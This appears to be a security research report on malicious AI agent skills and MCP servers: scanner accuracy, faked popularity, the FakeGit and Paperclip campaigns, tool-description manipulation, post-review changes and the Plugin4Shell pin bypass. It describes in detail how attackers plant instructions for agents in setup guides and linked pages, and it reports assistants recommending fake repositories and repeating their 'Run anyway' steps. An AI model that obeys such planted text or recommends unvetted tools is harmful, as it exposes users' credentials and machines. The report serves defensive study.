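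VirusTotal's result depends heavily on the sample. The share of malicious skills it caught varied by 66 percentage points between parts of the benchmark, and it rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top when only real malicious skills were counted. Antivirus companies had probably already seen the malware in the real skills, whereas the generated skills were new. Its low false-alarm rate also makes it look more accurate than it is, because the harmless skills came from ClawHub, which already used VirusTotal to screen them.

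Snyk's result is a reason to be cautious about companies' tests of their own products. Snyk reported that its most serious alerts caught 90 to 100% of the malicious skills it had confirmed and flagged none of the top 100 skills on Skills.sh. On MalSkillBench, its scanner caught only 28.7% of malicious skills. Guo and colleagues list the scanner as rule-based, so they may not have tested the language models that Snyk also uses.

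Newer detectors do better. In September 2026, Ou and colleagues reported that their detector, SkillLite, scored an F1 of 0.905 on MalSkillBench. F1 combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of flags that are right, and 1 is perfect. SkillLite scored 0.807 on a test built from the real malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good scanner will be wrong about most of the skills it flags if malicious skills are rare. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 0.5% are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 45 malicious skills and about 498 non-malicious ones.

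- There are 50 malicious skills, and the scanner flags 45 of them.
- There are 9,950 harmless skills, and it flags about 498 of them.

That makes 543 flags, of which 45 are right, or one in twelve. In general, if b is the share of skills that are malicious, r the share of those that the scanner catches and f the share of harmless skills that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

br / (br + (1 − b)f)

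The same scanner's flags would have been right much more often at the start of the ClawHavoc campaign, about 71% of the time if 12% of skills were malicious.

If 50 of 10,000 skills (0.5%) were malicious and Sentry performed as it did on MalSkillBench, only about one in 48 of its flags would be right. About half of VirusTotal's flags would be right, but it would miss 39 of the 50 malicious skills. Real scans have given similar results. In the February study by Liu and colleagues, the first scan flagged 27 skills for each one the researchers later confirmed as malicious.

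A marketplace could choose to act on a skill only when two scanners flag it. If both scanners were as accurate as the one in the example and their mistakes were unrelated, about 62% of the skills they both flagged would be malicious. But different scanners can make the same mistake about a harmless skill. Holzbauer and colleagues checked some skills against their projects. Two scanners had flagged every one of these skills, but nearly all of them looked harmless.

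False alarms matter because they lead people to ignore warnings or remove useful software. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran SkillSpector's rules, without its language model, on a small company's skills. The scanner advised against installing 15 of the 53, nearly all of them official plugins from the makers of the company's tools. Security checks can also miss malicious skills. ThreatRoundup reports that one from the campaign AIR Security found was still on Skills.sh in late November, with three security audits all marked as passed.

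A scanner is therefore useful for choosing which skills to examine by hand or run in a sandbox. Holzbauer and colleagues' check of the surrounding project cost about one US cent per skill, so a marketplace could afford to run it on every flagged skill.

### What skills load from elsewhere

Researchers have counted skills far more thoroughly than they have traced what skills load. A full inclusion graph for an agent would include the web addresses each skill contacts, the software packages it installs, their dependencies, and any other skills or MCP servers its instructions direct the agent to use. Few studies record any of this, so there is no good equivalent yet of the counts of outside domains per web page.

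Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetched content from third parties, such as web pages or forum posts. They also found that 2.9% of skills could load code or instructions from an outside address while running, compared with 21% of the confirmed malicious skills.

ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* reports that 33% of the skills it analysed communicated over the internet without checks or limits. Under 1% loaded programs from unverified sources, and under 1% looked for new instructions there. These studies count the skills that use outside material, but don't identify whose it is or how long the chains are.

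The chains can reach a lot of people. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers a skill that has agents download the latest version of the skill's instructions every few hours. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that whoever runs Moltbook could use this to send malicious instructions to the agents of all 1.5 million users.

The first forecast was that people would load code from more outside parties, and that more of it would arrive indirectly. The supply of skills has grown, but the forecast was about the number of outside parties per user, which these studies didn't measure. In one small example of indirect arrival, Churchill's company had written 6 of its 53 skills, and the other 47 had come bundled with its tools. The 2.9% is far below the third of websites that in 2016 loaded files from parties they hadn't chosen, but it leaves out ordinary software packages, which may be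 the most common way for a skill to bring in other people's code.

To learn which companies skills depend on, researchers would have to run the skills, as the web studies ran the scripts on each page. Liu and colleagues recorded the network traffic of 4,287 skills to look for theft, and the same method would work for popular, harmless skills.

The evidence is better for the second forecast, that a few suppliers would dominate while poorly maintained ones kept their users. GitHub hosts most skills, and Holzbauer and colleagues describe the marketplaces as largely a way to find skills there. Use is also concentrated. Of 62,219 skills they checked on Skills.sh, only 755 had more than 1,000 installations, and those 755 came from 171 of the 8,451 repositories.

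Poor maintenance is common too. Marketplace listings pointed to 21,800 skills that no longer existed in their repositories, much as old script tags point to dead domains. Attackers could take over some of the abandoned projects. But nobody has shown how long people keep using a skill after its author stops maintaining it, so this half of the forecast remains untested for skills.

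## How malicious tools get chosen

A malicious skill or MCP server does no harm until an agent loads it, so its author needs people or agents to choose it. A person may find the tool and install it, often because a marketplace lists it near the top. Some agents also look for tools themselves. OpenClaw agents, for example, get new skills from ClawHub, as Koi's *ClawHavoc* explains. Then, if several available tools could do a job, the model picks one to call.

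All of these choices rely on signals that a tool's author can influence, usually at little cost.

### What it costs to look popular

*How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) examines how easily the owner of an open-source project could fake the common measures of popularity. The first four rows of this table come from that paper.

| Signal | Who relies on it | What it takes to fake |
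|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | People, trending lists | €0.08 for a star that GitHub is likely to remove within a month, €0.80 for one that lasts |
| Downloads | People, marketplace rankings | A script that downloads the file repeatedly |
| Recent activity | People | A made-up history of changes |
| Number of projects that depend on it | Package rankings | Dummy packages that list it as a dependency |
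| Name and author | People, agents | A free account with a similar name |
| Description | Marketplace search, agents | A few extra words |

Spammers can fake popularity on a large scale. Swierzy and colleagues found 71,710 spam packages on npm linked to a scheme that rewarded widely used projects. These packages made up about 2% of the registry. Of the 1,000 packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were spam.

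Fake stars are less common. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) estimates that they made up at most 1% of stars in any month up to December 2024, although fake-star campaigns surged that year. Only 78 of the repositories with such campaigns (0.42%) reached GitHub's trending page. Buying stars therefore rarely makes a project famous, but a few dozen can make a new project look established.

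Marketplace search depends on text as well as popularity. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, modelled a search on ClawHub's, in which a skill's score is

word match + similarity in meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

With natural logarithms, the first 579 downloads, about the average for a ClawHub skill, add 0.51 to the score. Increasing the total tenfold adds only another 0.18, so the first few hundred fake downloads raise the score the most.

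The researchers added about 20 tokens of text to real skills to bring them closer in meaning to a search term. When the search ranked skills only by similarity in meaning, 56% of the altered skills reached the top three out of about 20, compared with about 15% by chance. When it used the full score, altered skills with an average number of downloads won 74% of comparisons. In a test of brand-new skills, altered versions with no downloads won 94% of comparisons at launch but 40% an hour later, presumably because their rivals had gained downloads. Counting downloads therefore holds back an unknown skill, unless its author uses a script to download it repeatedly.

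### FakeGit

In July 2026, the browser security company Island published *AgentBaiting*, a report on FakeGit, a campaign that spread malware through about 7,600 GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers. Island found over 600 listings for these in public catalogues, including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market, though one repository could have several listings.

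A typical fake was advertised as an MCP server for Databricks, a data analysis platform, with 263 tools. Its instructions were to download a ZIP file, extract it and run the program inside. The ZIP contained only a launcher, a program for running scripts and a malicious script disguised as a text file. In this campaign, such scripts led to StealC, malware that steals passwords and active logins.

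Other fakes relied on a real project's reputation. One copied the name of awesome-claude-skills, a collection with more than 67,000 stars. The copy had 63 stars, which would have cost between €5 and €50 at the prices above, though Island doesn't say whether the attackers bought them.

Some catalogues reproduced a fake project's instructions in full, including the link to the malware. Island couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted the listings or the catalogues had collected them automatically.

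Island also counted more than 14 million downloads, but from only about 200 of the campaign's repositories, many of which had nothing to do with skills or MCP. Thousands of others kept the ZIP file among the project's own files, for which GitHub doesn't publish download counts. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* adds that not every download led to an infection. The number of people who ran a fake skill or MCP server is therefore unknown.

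### How agents came to recommend the fakes

Island asked three AI products for tools without giving them any links. It asked Claude Code to find a free skill for writing cinematic prompts, along with installation instructions. Claude searched the web, followed results through a marketplace to GitHub and opened two repositories, one genuine and one from FakeGit. It recommended the genuine one but offered the fake as an alternative and repeated its instructions, which included clicking "Run anyway" if a security warning appeared. In other runs, Claude looked more closely at the fake and refused to recommend it.

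Gemini and ChatGPT both received the request "give me a free walmart mcp server link". Gemini's first recommendation was a FakeGit repository. ChatGPT listed three options and called the same repository the best place to start.

That repository had only five stars, so popularity probably didn't matter much. The agents more likely chose it because it matched the request almost word for word and had few competitors. The attack didn't need prompt injection because the agents treated the attackers' instructions as documentation.

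Island sells security software, chose these examples, and doesn't report how often the agents failed, so the tests show only that the mistake can happen. In all three examples, the user would still have had to run the file.

### Cloned skills with 1.7 million installs

*Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published by the security company Zenity in August 2026, describes an attacker who copied the AI tool Paperclip and its skills. The attacker created the copy on 2 July under the name getpaperclipai, which closely resembles the real project's paperclipai. By 5 July, one of the copied skills had 2,264 installs on the marketplace Skills.sh. The skills were still clean at that point.

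On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and keys. The skills reached eighth place on the marketplace's trending list that day. Zenity Labs noticed them on 1 August, when they were still trending. Skills.sh and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report.

The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. PyPI probably benefits from having more people and scanners watching it, but the packages were also easier to catch because they contained the password stealer itself, while the skills contained only an instruction to fetch it.

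By 2 August, the family's install counters added up to more than 1.7 million, but Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a count of unique users. On 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs and all six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. People choosing skills one by one would be unlikely to produce such even totals. More likely, one command often installed the whole family and raised all six counters. If so, the 1.7 million installs came from roughly 280,000 commands, and one person or automated system could have run many of them.

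Some of the installs may not have been genuine. More than 2,000 in three days is a lot for an unknown copy, so either the lookalike name worked very quickly or somebody used a script to generate installs. Installing a skill also didn't necessarily run the malware, because an agent opened the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

An install count is therefore poor evidence of how many victims a skill has or whether it is safe. But a high count can put a skill on a trending list, where more people see it. Zenity (2026) also reports that a different malicious skill went undetected for months, passing 250,000 installs and entering a popular registry's top 150.

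### How far wording sways a model

Several experiments have measured how much the wording of a tool's name and description affects a model's choice.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of the same tool and edited one copy's description. They ran each request twice, reversing the order of the tools the second time. The most effective single sentence called the tool the best for its purpose and told the model to use it whenever possible. Saha and colleagues tried similar sentences on 100 real ClawHub skills.

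*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) had a language model rewrite a tool's name and description over ten rounds, using the results of each round to improve the next. The tool competed with four others that did the same job.

These studies do not show whether models respond to praise itself or to the extra information and length that often come with it. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested this by adding praise that made no checkable claim, such as calling a weather tool "world-class", and using neutral filler to even out the lengths.

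| Study | Models | Trials | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B | 516 per model for each edit | GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited copy in 78% of trials and the original in 11%; for Qwen, 67% and 9% |
| Saha and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B | 2,000 per model | Models picked the edited skill 77.6% of the time on average, where 50% would be even |
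| Sneh and colleagues | Six, including DeepSeek Chat and Llama 3.1 8B | 100 requests per tool | The rewritten tool's share rose from about 20% to between 34% (Llama) and 82% (DeepSeek) |
| Wang | GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini | 12,760 and 3,480 | Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share by 44 and 43 percentage points |

A simple method can be enough for an attacker. Sneh and colleagues found that adding the same few boastful sentences to every tool's description worked better than their automatic rewriting on five of the six models. False claims of popularity can also work. When Faghih and colleagues claimed that 100,000 people trusted a tool, GPT-4.1 used it about 29% more than the original, though the claim barely affected Qwen.

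The order of the tools can matter even more. In Wang's study, when two tools had identical descriptions, a tool's share of selections was about 72 percentage points higher if it was listed first. Smaller tests with other models mostly found the same preference, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second position. If an agent keeps a marketplace's order, a high ranking could help a tool both by getting it onto the model's list and by putting it near the top.

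*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025), however, found that promotional wording had little consistent influence on which tools models chose. The study gave seven models ten groups of five equivalent tools with their real descriptions, and the best predictor of a model's choice was how closely the description matched the request. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other results, because real descriptions differ in many ways at once, and with only 50 tools, the effect of promotional wording would be hard to separate from the rest. *BiasBusters* is better evidence of how models usually choose between ordinary tools, but the experiments that change one sentence at a time better show what an attacker could achieve.

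Large effects are also less surprising when the tools are equivalent, because the model has no good reason to prefer either. Wang therefore tested whether praise could make a model pick a tool that couldn't do the job. Praise never had this effect when the tool covered the wrong region or language. But when the tool's numerical limit was too low, such as a 5 MB maximum for a 300 MB file, praise raised GPT-5.4-nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51%. For malicious tools, though, equivalence is the realistic case, because an attacker can copy a genuine tool, as with the fake Postmark server.

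None of the four studies in the table tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may be harder to sway.

Blankenstein and colleagues suggest having a small model list the tools that can do the job, then choosing one of them at random. Their filter kept 89% of the suitable tools and almost never let in an unsuitable one. Choosing at random makes competition between honest providers fairer, but it offers little protection against an attacker who publishes copies. If one of five suitable tools is malicious, it has a 20% chance of being chosen. If the attacker adds four copies, five of the nine tools are malicious, and the chance of choosing one rises to 56%.

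### The comparison with advertising

Like malicious adverts, malicious tools depend on bought or faked prominence and can reach their victims through a chain of intermediaries. FakeGit's instructions passed from GitHub to a catalogue, and an agent could then pass them to its user. Each step made the project look more established, though often nobody had checked it.

Cloaking is expensive for advertisers because they pay for each view, but a listing in a catalogue can reach any number of people for the same small effort. Wang knows of no tool registry that auctions positions as search engines do.

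Adverts also usually carry a label. In Wang's exploratory tests, marking a tool as "Sponsored" cut its share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models. But an attacker won't add that label, and a model can't ignore a tool's description as a reader might ignore an advert, because the description also explains what the tool does.

The most important difference is that an agent can act on what it reads. By the late 2010s, malicious adverts increasingly had to persuade a person to download or enter something, whereas the Paperclip setup guide contained commands addressed directly to the agent. When Zenity Labs ran the skills with an agent in a sandbox, the malware collected credentials.

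An attacker with access to the model an agent uses can also test a tool's description on it before publishing. Thousands of agents may use that same model, whereas an advertiser has to persuade many different people. In *MetaCascade*, Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026) refined skill descriptions through repeated trial competitions. In later tests, two agents found and selected the resulting skills about 74% of the time on average.

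## Tools that change after review

People and agents judge a tool by its contents when they choose it, but the agent may load it weeks later, and often nobody checks whether the contents have changed. Programmers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use". The copied Paperclip skills, for example, kept the same names, listings and install counts after the attacker altered them.

Content can change in at least four places between approval and loading:

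| What changes | Who can change it | When the agent gets the new content |
|---|---|---|
| A web page that a skill links to | The page's owner | The next time the agent opens the page |
| A remote server's descriptions and replies | The server's operator | On the next connection or tool call |
| A software package | The publisher, or anyone with the publisher's login | At the next installation or update |
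| The repository behind a marketplace listing | Whoever owns the repository's name at the time | At the next installation or update |

According to the software company Red Hat (2026), each installation of a Claude Code plugin fetches whatever is in the repository at that moment, so one malicious change reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards. Red Hat also notes that users approve only the installation. One of the plugin's skills may then run a command that starts a script, which contacts an MCP server, without separate approval for any of these steps.

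### AIR's test skill

In June 2026 the security firm AIR published an experiment that used the first route in the table. It had written a skill called brand-landingpage, which interviewed users about their brand and then built a web page with Stitch, a real design tool from Google. The Hacker News describes what AIR did next:

1. It submitted the skill to a GitHub repository that had about 36,000 stars and already contained 156 skills. The repository accepted it after a few days, so the new skill appeared to have 36,000 stars.
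2. It tried the skill on scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and on those built into Skills.sh. All of them passed it.
3. It ran an Instagram advert aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.
4. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced a web page that the skill linked to. The new page told agents to download and run a script, which sent the user's email address to AIR.

The link pointed to stitch-design.ai, a domain that AIR controlled, while Google's tool is at stitch.withgoogle.com. At first the link led to Google's real documentation. The buyer who attacked the New York Times in 2009 used much the same trick.

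Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the skill's text, which was still on GitHub in September. The text instructed the agent to treat the linked documentation as "the ground truth", to install the Stitch software if it was missing, and not to bother the user with the technicalities. Hoppe points out that a legitimate guide to new software could contain all these instructions, and that only the address was wrong. A scanner could have flagged the unfamiliar domain, but about 18% of ClawHub skills fetch material from third parties, so flagging every outside link would raise many false alarms.

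AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. Nobody has confirmed that figure, and AIR used its report to promote a skill marketplace it was about to launch. AIR also claims it could have taken full control of every agent, but that would have depended on each agent's permissions. Hoppe could verify the submission to the repository, its review and the wording of the skill, because all three are public.

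There is also independent evidence that the scanners are easy to evade. Three weeks before AIR's report, the security firm Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners on Skills.sh. It concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes. This weakness differs slightly from a change after review, because the skill is already malicious when the scanner checks it.

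The Paperclip attacker used a changeable link in a real attack. The altered setup guide told agents to download a program from the attacker's server and run it immediately, so the attacker could replace the program without editing the skill again. Monperrus (2026) notes in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* that people have long recognised downloading and immediately running a program this way as dangerous.

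According to Zenity Labs, the attacker began changing the repository on 6 July, adding code that downloaded the malware when someone used certain functions of the copied Paperclip program. The attacker added the setup guide on 11 July and, on 30 July, a script that ran during installation. Someone who had approved the project on 5 July would have had to check it again after each change.

### Abandoned repositories

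An attacker can also take over a skill that someone else wrote. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly link to GitHub for the skills they list, and the owner of a GitHub address can change.

Suppose a marketplace links to a skill in the GitHub repository alice/pdf-tools, and the developer later changes their username from alice to alice-dev. GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, so the marketplace's link still works. But if a stranger registers the name alice, which is now free, and creates a repository called pdf-tools, the redirect stops and the link leads to the stranger's code. GitHub prevents this by retiring a project's old name, but only if the project has had enough downloads.

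Holzbauer and colleagues looked for skills that were open to this attack. They registered the abandoned usernames and entered the old repository names in GitHub's form for new repositories to see whether GitHub would allow them, but did not create the repositories. They found seven vulnerable repositories, which supplied 121 listed skills, 77 on Skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory. They altered none of the skills and kept the usernames so that nobody else could take them.

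Most of these skills had few users. Among those on Skills.sh, the median skill had 25 downloads and the most popular had 2,032. The full number of vulnerable skills is probably higher than the researchers found, because they had to register each account by hand and so tested only repositories with at least five stars.

*Plugin4Shell*, which AIR published later, refers to earlier work in which repository takeovers affected 925 skills and 134,000 agents, or about 145 agents per skill. AIR presents this as evidence that an attacker doesn't need to publish anything new. Like the 26,000, these figures come only from AIR.

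The vulnerable repositories closely resemble the 56 expired script domains that researchers found in 2012. In both cases, a link still pointed to a name that its original owner no longer held, and a stranger could claim that name, cheaply for a domain and for free for a GitHub account.

The expired domains gave quicker access to more people than hijacked skill repositories do. Whoever registered one could send code to the next visitor of a popular website, while a hijacked repository reaches only people who install or update the skill. But the skill's code can run with the agent's permissions, outside any browser. The skills problem is easier to fix. Each website had to find and remove its own dead tag, while a marketplace can protect all its users by keeping its own copies of skills, as ClawHub does. Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that the other two marketplaces do the same, with copies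 that nobody can alter after publication.

### What pins and signatures prove

Developers have several ways to detect or prevent changes, and they prove different things.

**Pinning** fixes an add-on to one exact version. Git, the system behind GitHub, stores each saved version of a project as a commit and identifies it by a hash, usually 40 characters long. A marketplace can review one commit and put its hash in the catalogue.

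An installer uses a **lock file** to record the exact version, and usually the hash, of every package it installs, including packages that other packages need. The next installation has to match the record.

The publisher creates a **signature** for each version with a private key, and the installer checks the signature with the matching public key. **Registry identity** is weaker because the registry confirms only which account published the add-on.

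| Check | What it proves | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Pin | The files are the ones somebody chose earlier | Whether they were safe, or what they will load later |
| Lock file | The same, for every package on the list | The same, plus anything installed outside the list |
| Signature | Someone with the key approved this version | Whether that person is honest, or stole the key |
| Registry identity | The publisher could log in to a particular account | Whether the account belongs to the company that users have in mind |

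Skill marketplaces often do little to check publishers' identities. ClawHub and SkillsDirectory rely on publishers' GitHub logins. Skills.sh requires no login and lists a skill once somebody installs it with its command-line tool. ramimac points out in *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* that two publishers can use the same skill name and that anyone can call a skill "official". A login requirement wouldn't have stopped the Paperclip attacker, who had a real GitHub account with a misleading name.

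Pinning wouldn't have stopped AIR's experiment either. The attack was on a page outside the skill, so the skill's files never changed and their hash would still have matched. Subresource Integrity has the same gap when a checked script loads an unchecked one. A skill's author can close this gap by copying the documentation into the skill's folder, so that the hash covers it too.

A pinned tool also misses security fixes until somebody updates the pin. One compromise is to accept new versions only after a delay, so that others have time to find problems. A one-day delay would have avoided the Paperclip attacker's two PyPI packages, which researchers caught within two hours. The malicious version of the fake Postmark server was available for up to eight days. The altered Paperclip skills were available for 22 days, so even a two-week delay wouldn't have helped. A delay therefore works better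 when people watch the marketplace closely.

Common standards may make these checks easier to build. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere, the developer of Cursor, published a shared plugin format in August 2026. But each agent still has to carry out the checks correctly, and in 2026 four of the most popular agents did not do so.

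### Plugin4Shell

Plugin4Shell is AIR's name for a design error in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI installed pinned plugins. The four tools requested the pinned commit but didn't check that they had received it.

The attack takes advantage of Git's naming rules. Git lets developers keep several lines of work in one repository, called branches, and give them almost any name. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that if a branch and a commit go by the same name, Git picks the branch. An attacker who controls a plugin's repository could use this as follows:

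1. The marketplace reviews the plugin and pins it to a commit, identified by its hash.
2. The attacker creates a branch whose name is that same 40-character hash, puts malicious code in it and makes it the repository's default branch.
3. The agent downloads the repository and asks Git for the hash. Git supplies the branch.
4. The agent installs the malicious code and reports that it has installed the pinned commit.

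Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw. It fetched the right commit, then referred to it as `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's standard label for what was just fetched. An attacker could give the default branch that same name, and Git would use the branch instead of the fetched commit.

A browser using Subresource Integrity checks the file it receives against a hash, but these agents used the hash only to request a commit, without checking what they received. Constantin describes the fix as one line of code that checks which commit the agent has and stops unless it matches the pin.

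AIR found the error in May 2026, told the four companies in June and published it on 17 September. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Fix | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179 | Released on 16 June; Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR the next day |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
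| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Still none on 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring the product |

The companies gave users little notice. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 list nine changes, none of them about pins, so users who relied on the notes had no reason to update quickly. GitHub's documentation still described pinned Copilot plugins as unaffected by changes in a repository's branches.

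Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin that someone has already installed could turn malicious at the next update without any action by the user (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*).

The practical risk was probably much smaller than the "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline. The attacker first had to control the repository of a plugin that people used. AIR also acknowledges that a marketplace could block the main version of the attack by accepting only repositories on GitHub, which rejects branch names that look like hashes. GitHub hosts most skills, and if it also hosts most plugins, then most plugins for three of the four agents were never open to this version. The variant that affected the fourth agent, Gemini CLI, would have worked on GitHub too.

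### Why nobody can pin a remote server

An agent never receives a remote MCP server's program, so it can hash only the server's replies, and many of those are supposed to change, such as a weather tool's forecasts. The operator could publish the program and its hash, but the agent normally couldn't verify that the server was running that program.

Hashing tool descriptions offers partial protection. When the user approves a server, the agent could store a hash of each tool's description and input schema. If a hash later changed, the agent could block the tool until the user had read and approved the new text. This would catch the kind of change that turns a harmless calculator into a way to redirect emails.

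Checking a tool's description against a stored hash wouldn't catch new code behind an unchanged description. The researchers who tested Amazon's review of Alexa skills exploited this gap by changing only the code on their server. The check also wouldn't catch a prompt injection in a tool's results, because the agent has no earlier version to compare them with. And if a description was malicious from the beginning, the agent would store its hash like any other.

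Operators could also sign their tool descriptions. As with signed scripts, this would reveal changes made by an intruder who lacked the key but not those made by a malicious operator, so signing is most useful alongside renewed approval.

But if users must approve every change again, a user with 20 servers that each revise a description once a month would get 240 requests a year. Nearly all would be about harmless edits, and the user would probably start approving them unread. An agent could make the requests quicker to judge by showing only the words that had changed.

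Users can pin a local server to one version, but many local servers just pass requests to a company's online service. Pinning such a server doesn't stop the company from changing what its service sends back.

### Forecasts 3 and 4

The third forecast was that attackers would take over trusted components as well as publish new malicious ones. The best-documented attacks on skills and MCP servers have not yet involved takeovers. The attackers behind the ClawHavoc and FakeGit campaigns, the fake Postmark server and the Paperclip copies all published the components themselves, although some were clean at first.

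The clearest recent takeover involved an ordinary software package. Trent describes an intrusion, reported by the security firm Mandiant in September 2026, in which an attacker hijacked a coding assistant's session at a software company and the assistant recommended a malicious package. After stealing logins, the attacker released a worm that spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories and infected one of the company's own packages. Similar attacks may be starting to happen through skills. The Taiwanese newspaper report *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (自由時報, 2026) says the attackers behind the infected GitHub repositories that AIR reported in November stole developers' credentials and then infected other projects.

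The forecast is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted for skills and MCP servers, because its test allows several years and agents have used skills for little more than one. Attackers may not have needed takeovers while a free lookalike could reach a trending list within days. If marketplaces get better at removing lookalikes, established skills will become more attractive targets, and the abandoned repositories show that some would be easy to take over.

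The fourth forecast was that reviewers and victims would see different content, either because attackers changed it after a review or because they targeted only certain users. Attackers have clearly changed agent tools after review, as the Paperclip skills and the fake Postmark server show.

There is much less evidence that these tools are used to target particular people. The Paperclip attacker's server could have sent different programs to different people, but Zenity Labs got the same password stealer each time it captured a reply. One part of the malware ran only once in each project folder, so a researcher who repeated a test in the same folder would not have seen that part run again.

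The forecast's stricter test starts with reports from victims, but most known cases come from researchers' scans. On the evidence so far, the forecast is half right. Once the Paperclip skills changed, anyone who followed the setup guide could have seen the attack, but the skills were still trending three weeks later.

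## Confining what an agent's tools can do

Scanners miss many malicious tools, and a pin covers only the files someone hashed. A user who can't be sure a tool is honest can still limit what it can do. Browsers have always limited web scripts to some extent, but a local MCP server or a script in a skill usually runs with all of the user's permissions.

### The dispute over MCP's launch command

An agent starts a local MCP server by running a command from its settings file, such as `python myapp.py`. The two programs then exchange messages through standard input and output, the text channels every program has, so developers call this arrangement stdio.

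In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called the mechanism for launching MCP servers a "critical, systemic vulnerability". MCP's official software kits pass the launch command to the operating system without checking that it starts an MCP server. If it starts something else, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run.

The security firm's attacks worked by getting an outsider's text into that command. OX Security describes several cases:

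- LangFlow, a program for building AI workflows, let people add a server without logging in. More than 915 copies were reachable from the public internet.
- The code editor Windsurf let its agent edit the settings file. A malicious website could get the agent to add a new server, whose command then ran immediately.
- Flowise had anticipated the problem and allowed only certain commands. One of them was `npx`, which runs npm packages, and it has an option that runs any other command.

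OX proposed that the kits accept only preset commands, block risky programs, or make developers set a flag marking the feature as dangerous. It also wanted marketplaces to require signed manifests. Anthropic declined. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a competing product, Anthropic told OX that the design "does represent a secure default". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that Anthropic made no separate public statement, so most of what is known about its reasoning comes from OX.

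The Model Context Protocol project's *Security Policy* states that stdio is not a sandbox and that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026) adds that developers' tools have worked this way for years. Git, npm and the code editor VS Code all run commands that they find in project files, some with weaker approval steps than MCP's. Hirschberg, who works for another security company, thinks the new danger is that an agent can write such files itself after a prompt injection. Hirschberg would prefer to ask the user for approval again whenever the file's contents change.

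Both sides have a point, because they are mostly discussing different attackers. OX has a good case about text from outsiders. Many separate projects made the same mistake, which suggests that developers don't notice the risk, and a safer default in the kits would have protected some of those projects. But checking the launch command does little about a malicious server that the user has chosen to install, because an approved command such as `python` will start that server too.

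OX's figure of over 150 million downloads also exaggerates the exposure. It seems to be the sum of 73 million downloads of MCP's Python kit, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP. The last two depend on the first, so one installation can count twice. A copy is open to this attack only if an outsider can influence the command. OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public servers and estimated the total at up to 200,000.

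### Sandboxes, containers and WebAssembly

An operating-system sandbox attaches rules to a program. Whenever the program tries to open a file or make a connection, the operating system checks the rules, which also apply to any other program it starts. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives the default rules in Claude Code's version:

- A command can change files only in the project folder.
- It can read the rest of the computer, except for certain denied folders.
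- It can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows approved domains.

Under these rules, the password-stealing server that Kaspersky built for its test could still have read many of the files it targeted, but it couldn't have sent them to an unapproved address. But Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. That normally includes a skill's script, which the agent runs as a shell command, but not local MCP servers (Anthropic). A user can sandbox a local server by starting it through the same sandbox software.

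A container gives a program its own file system, with only the folders the user shares. A virtual machine also has its own operating system kernel, so a flaw in the user's kernel is less likely to let the program out. These barriers are strong but can be inconvenient. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, at first ran local MCP servers inside a virtual machine. Anthropic later moved them out because they were hard to audit, they broke when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed to talk to databases on the user's computer.

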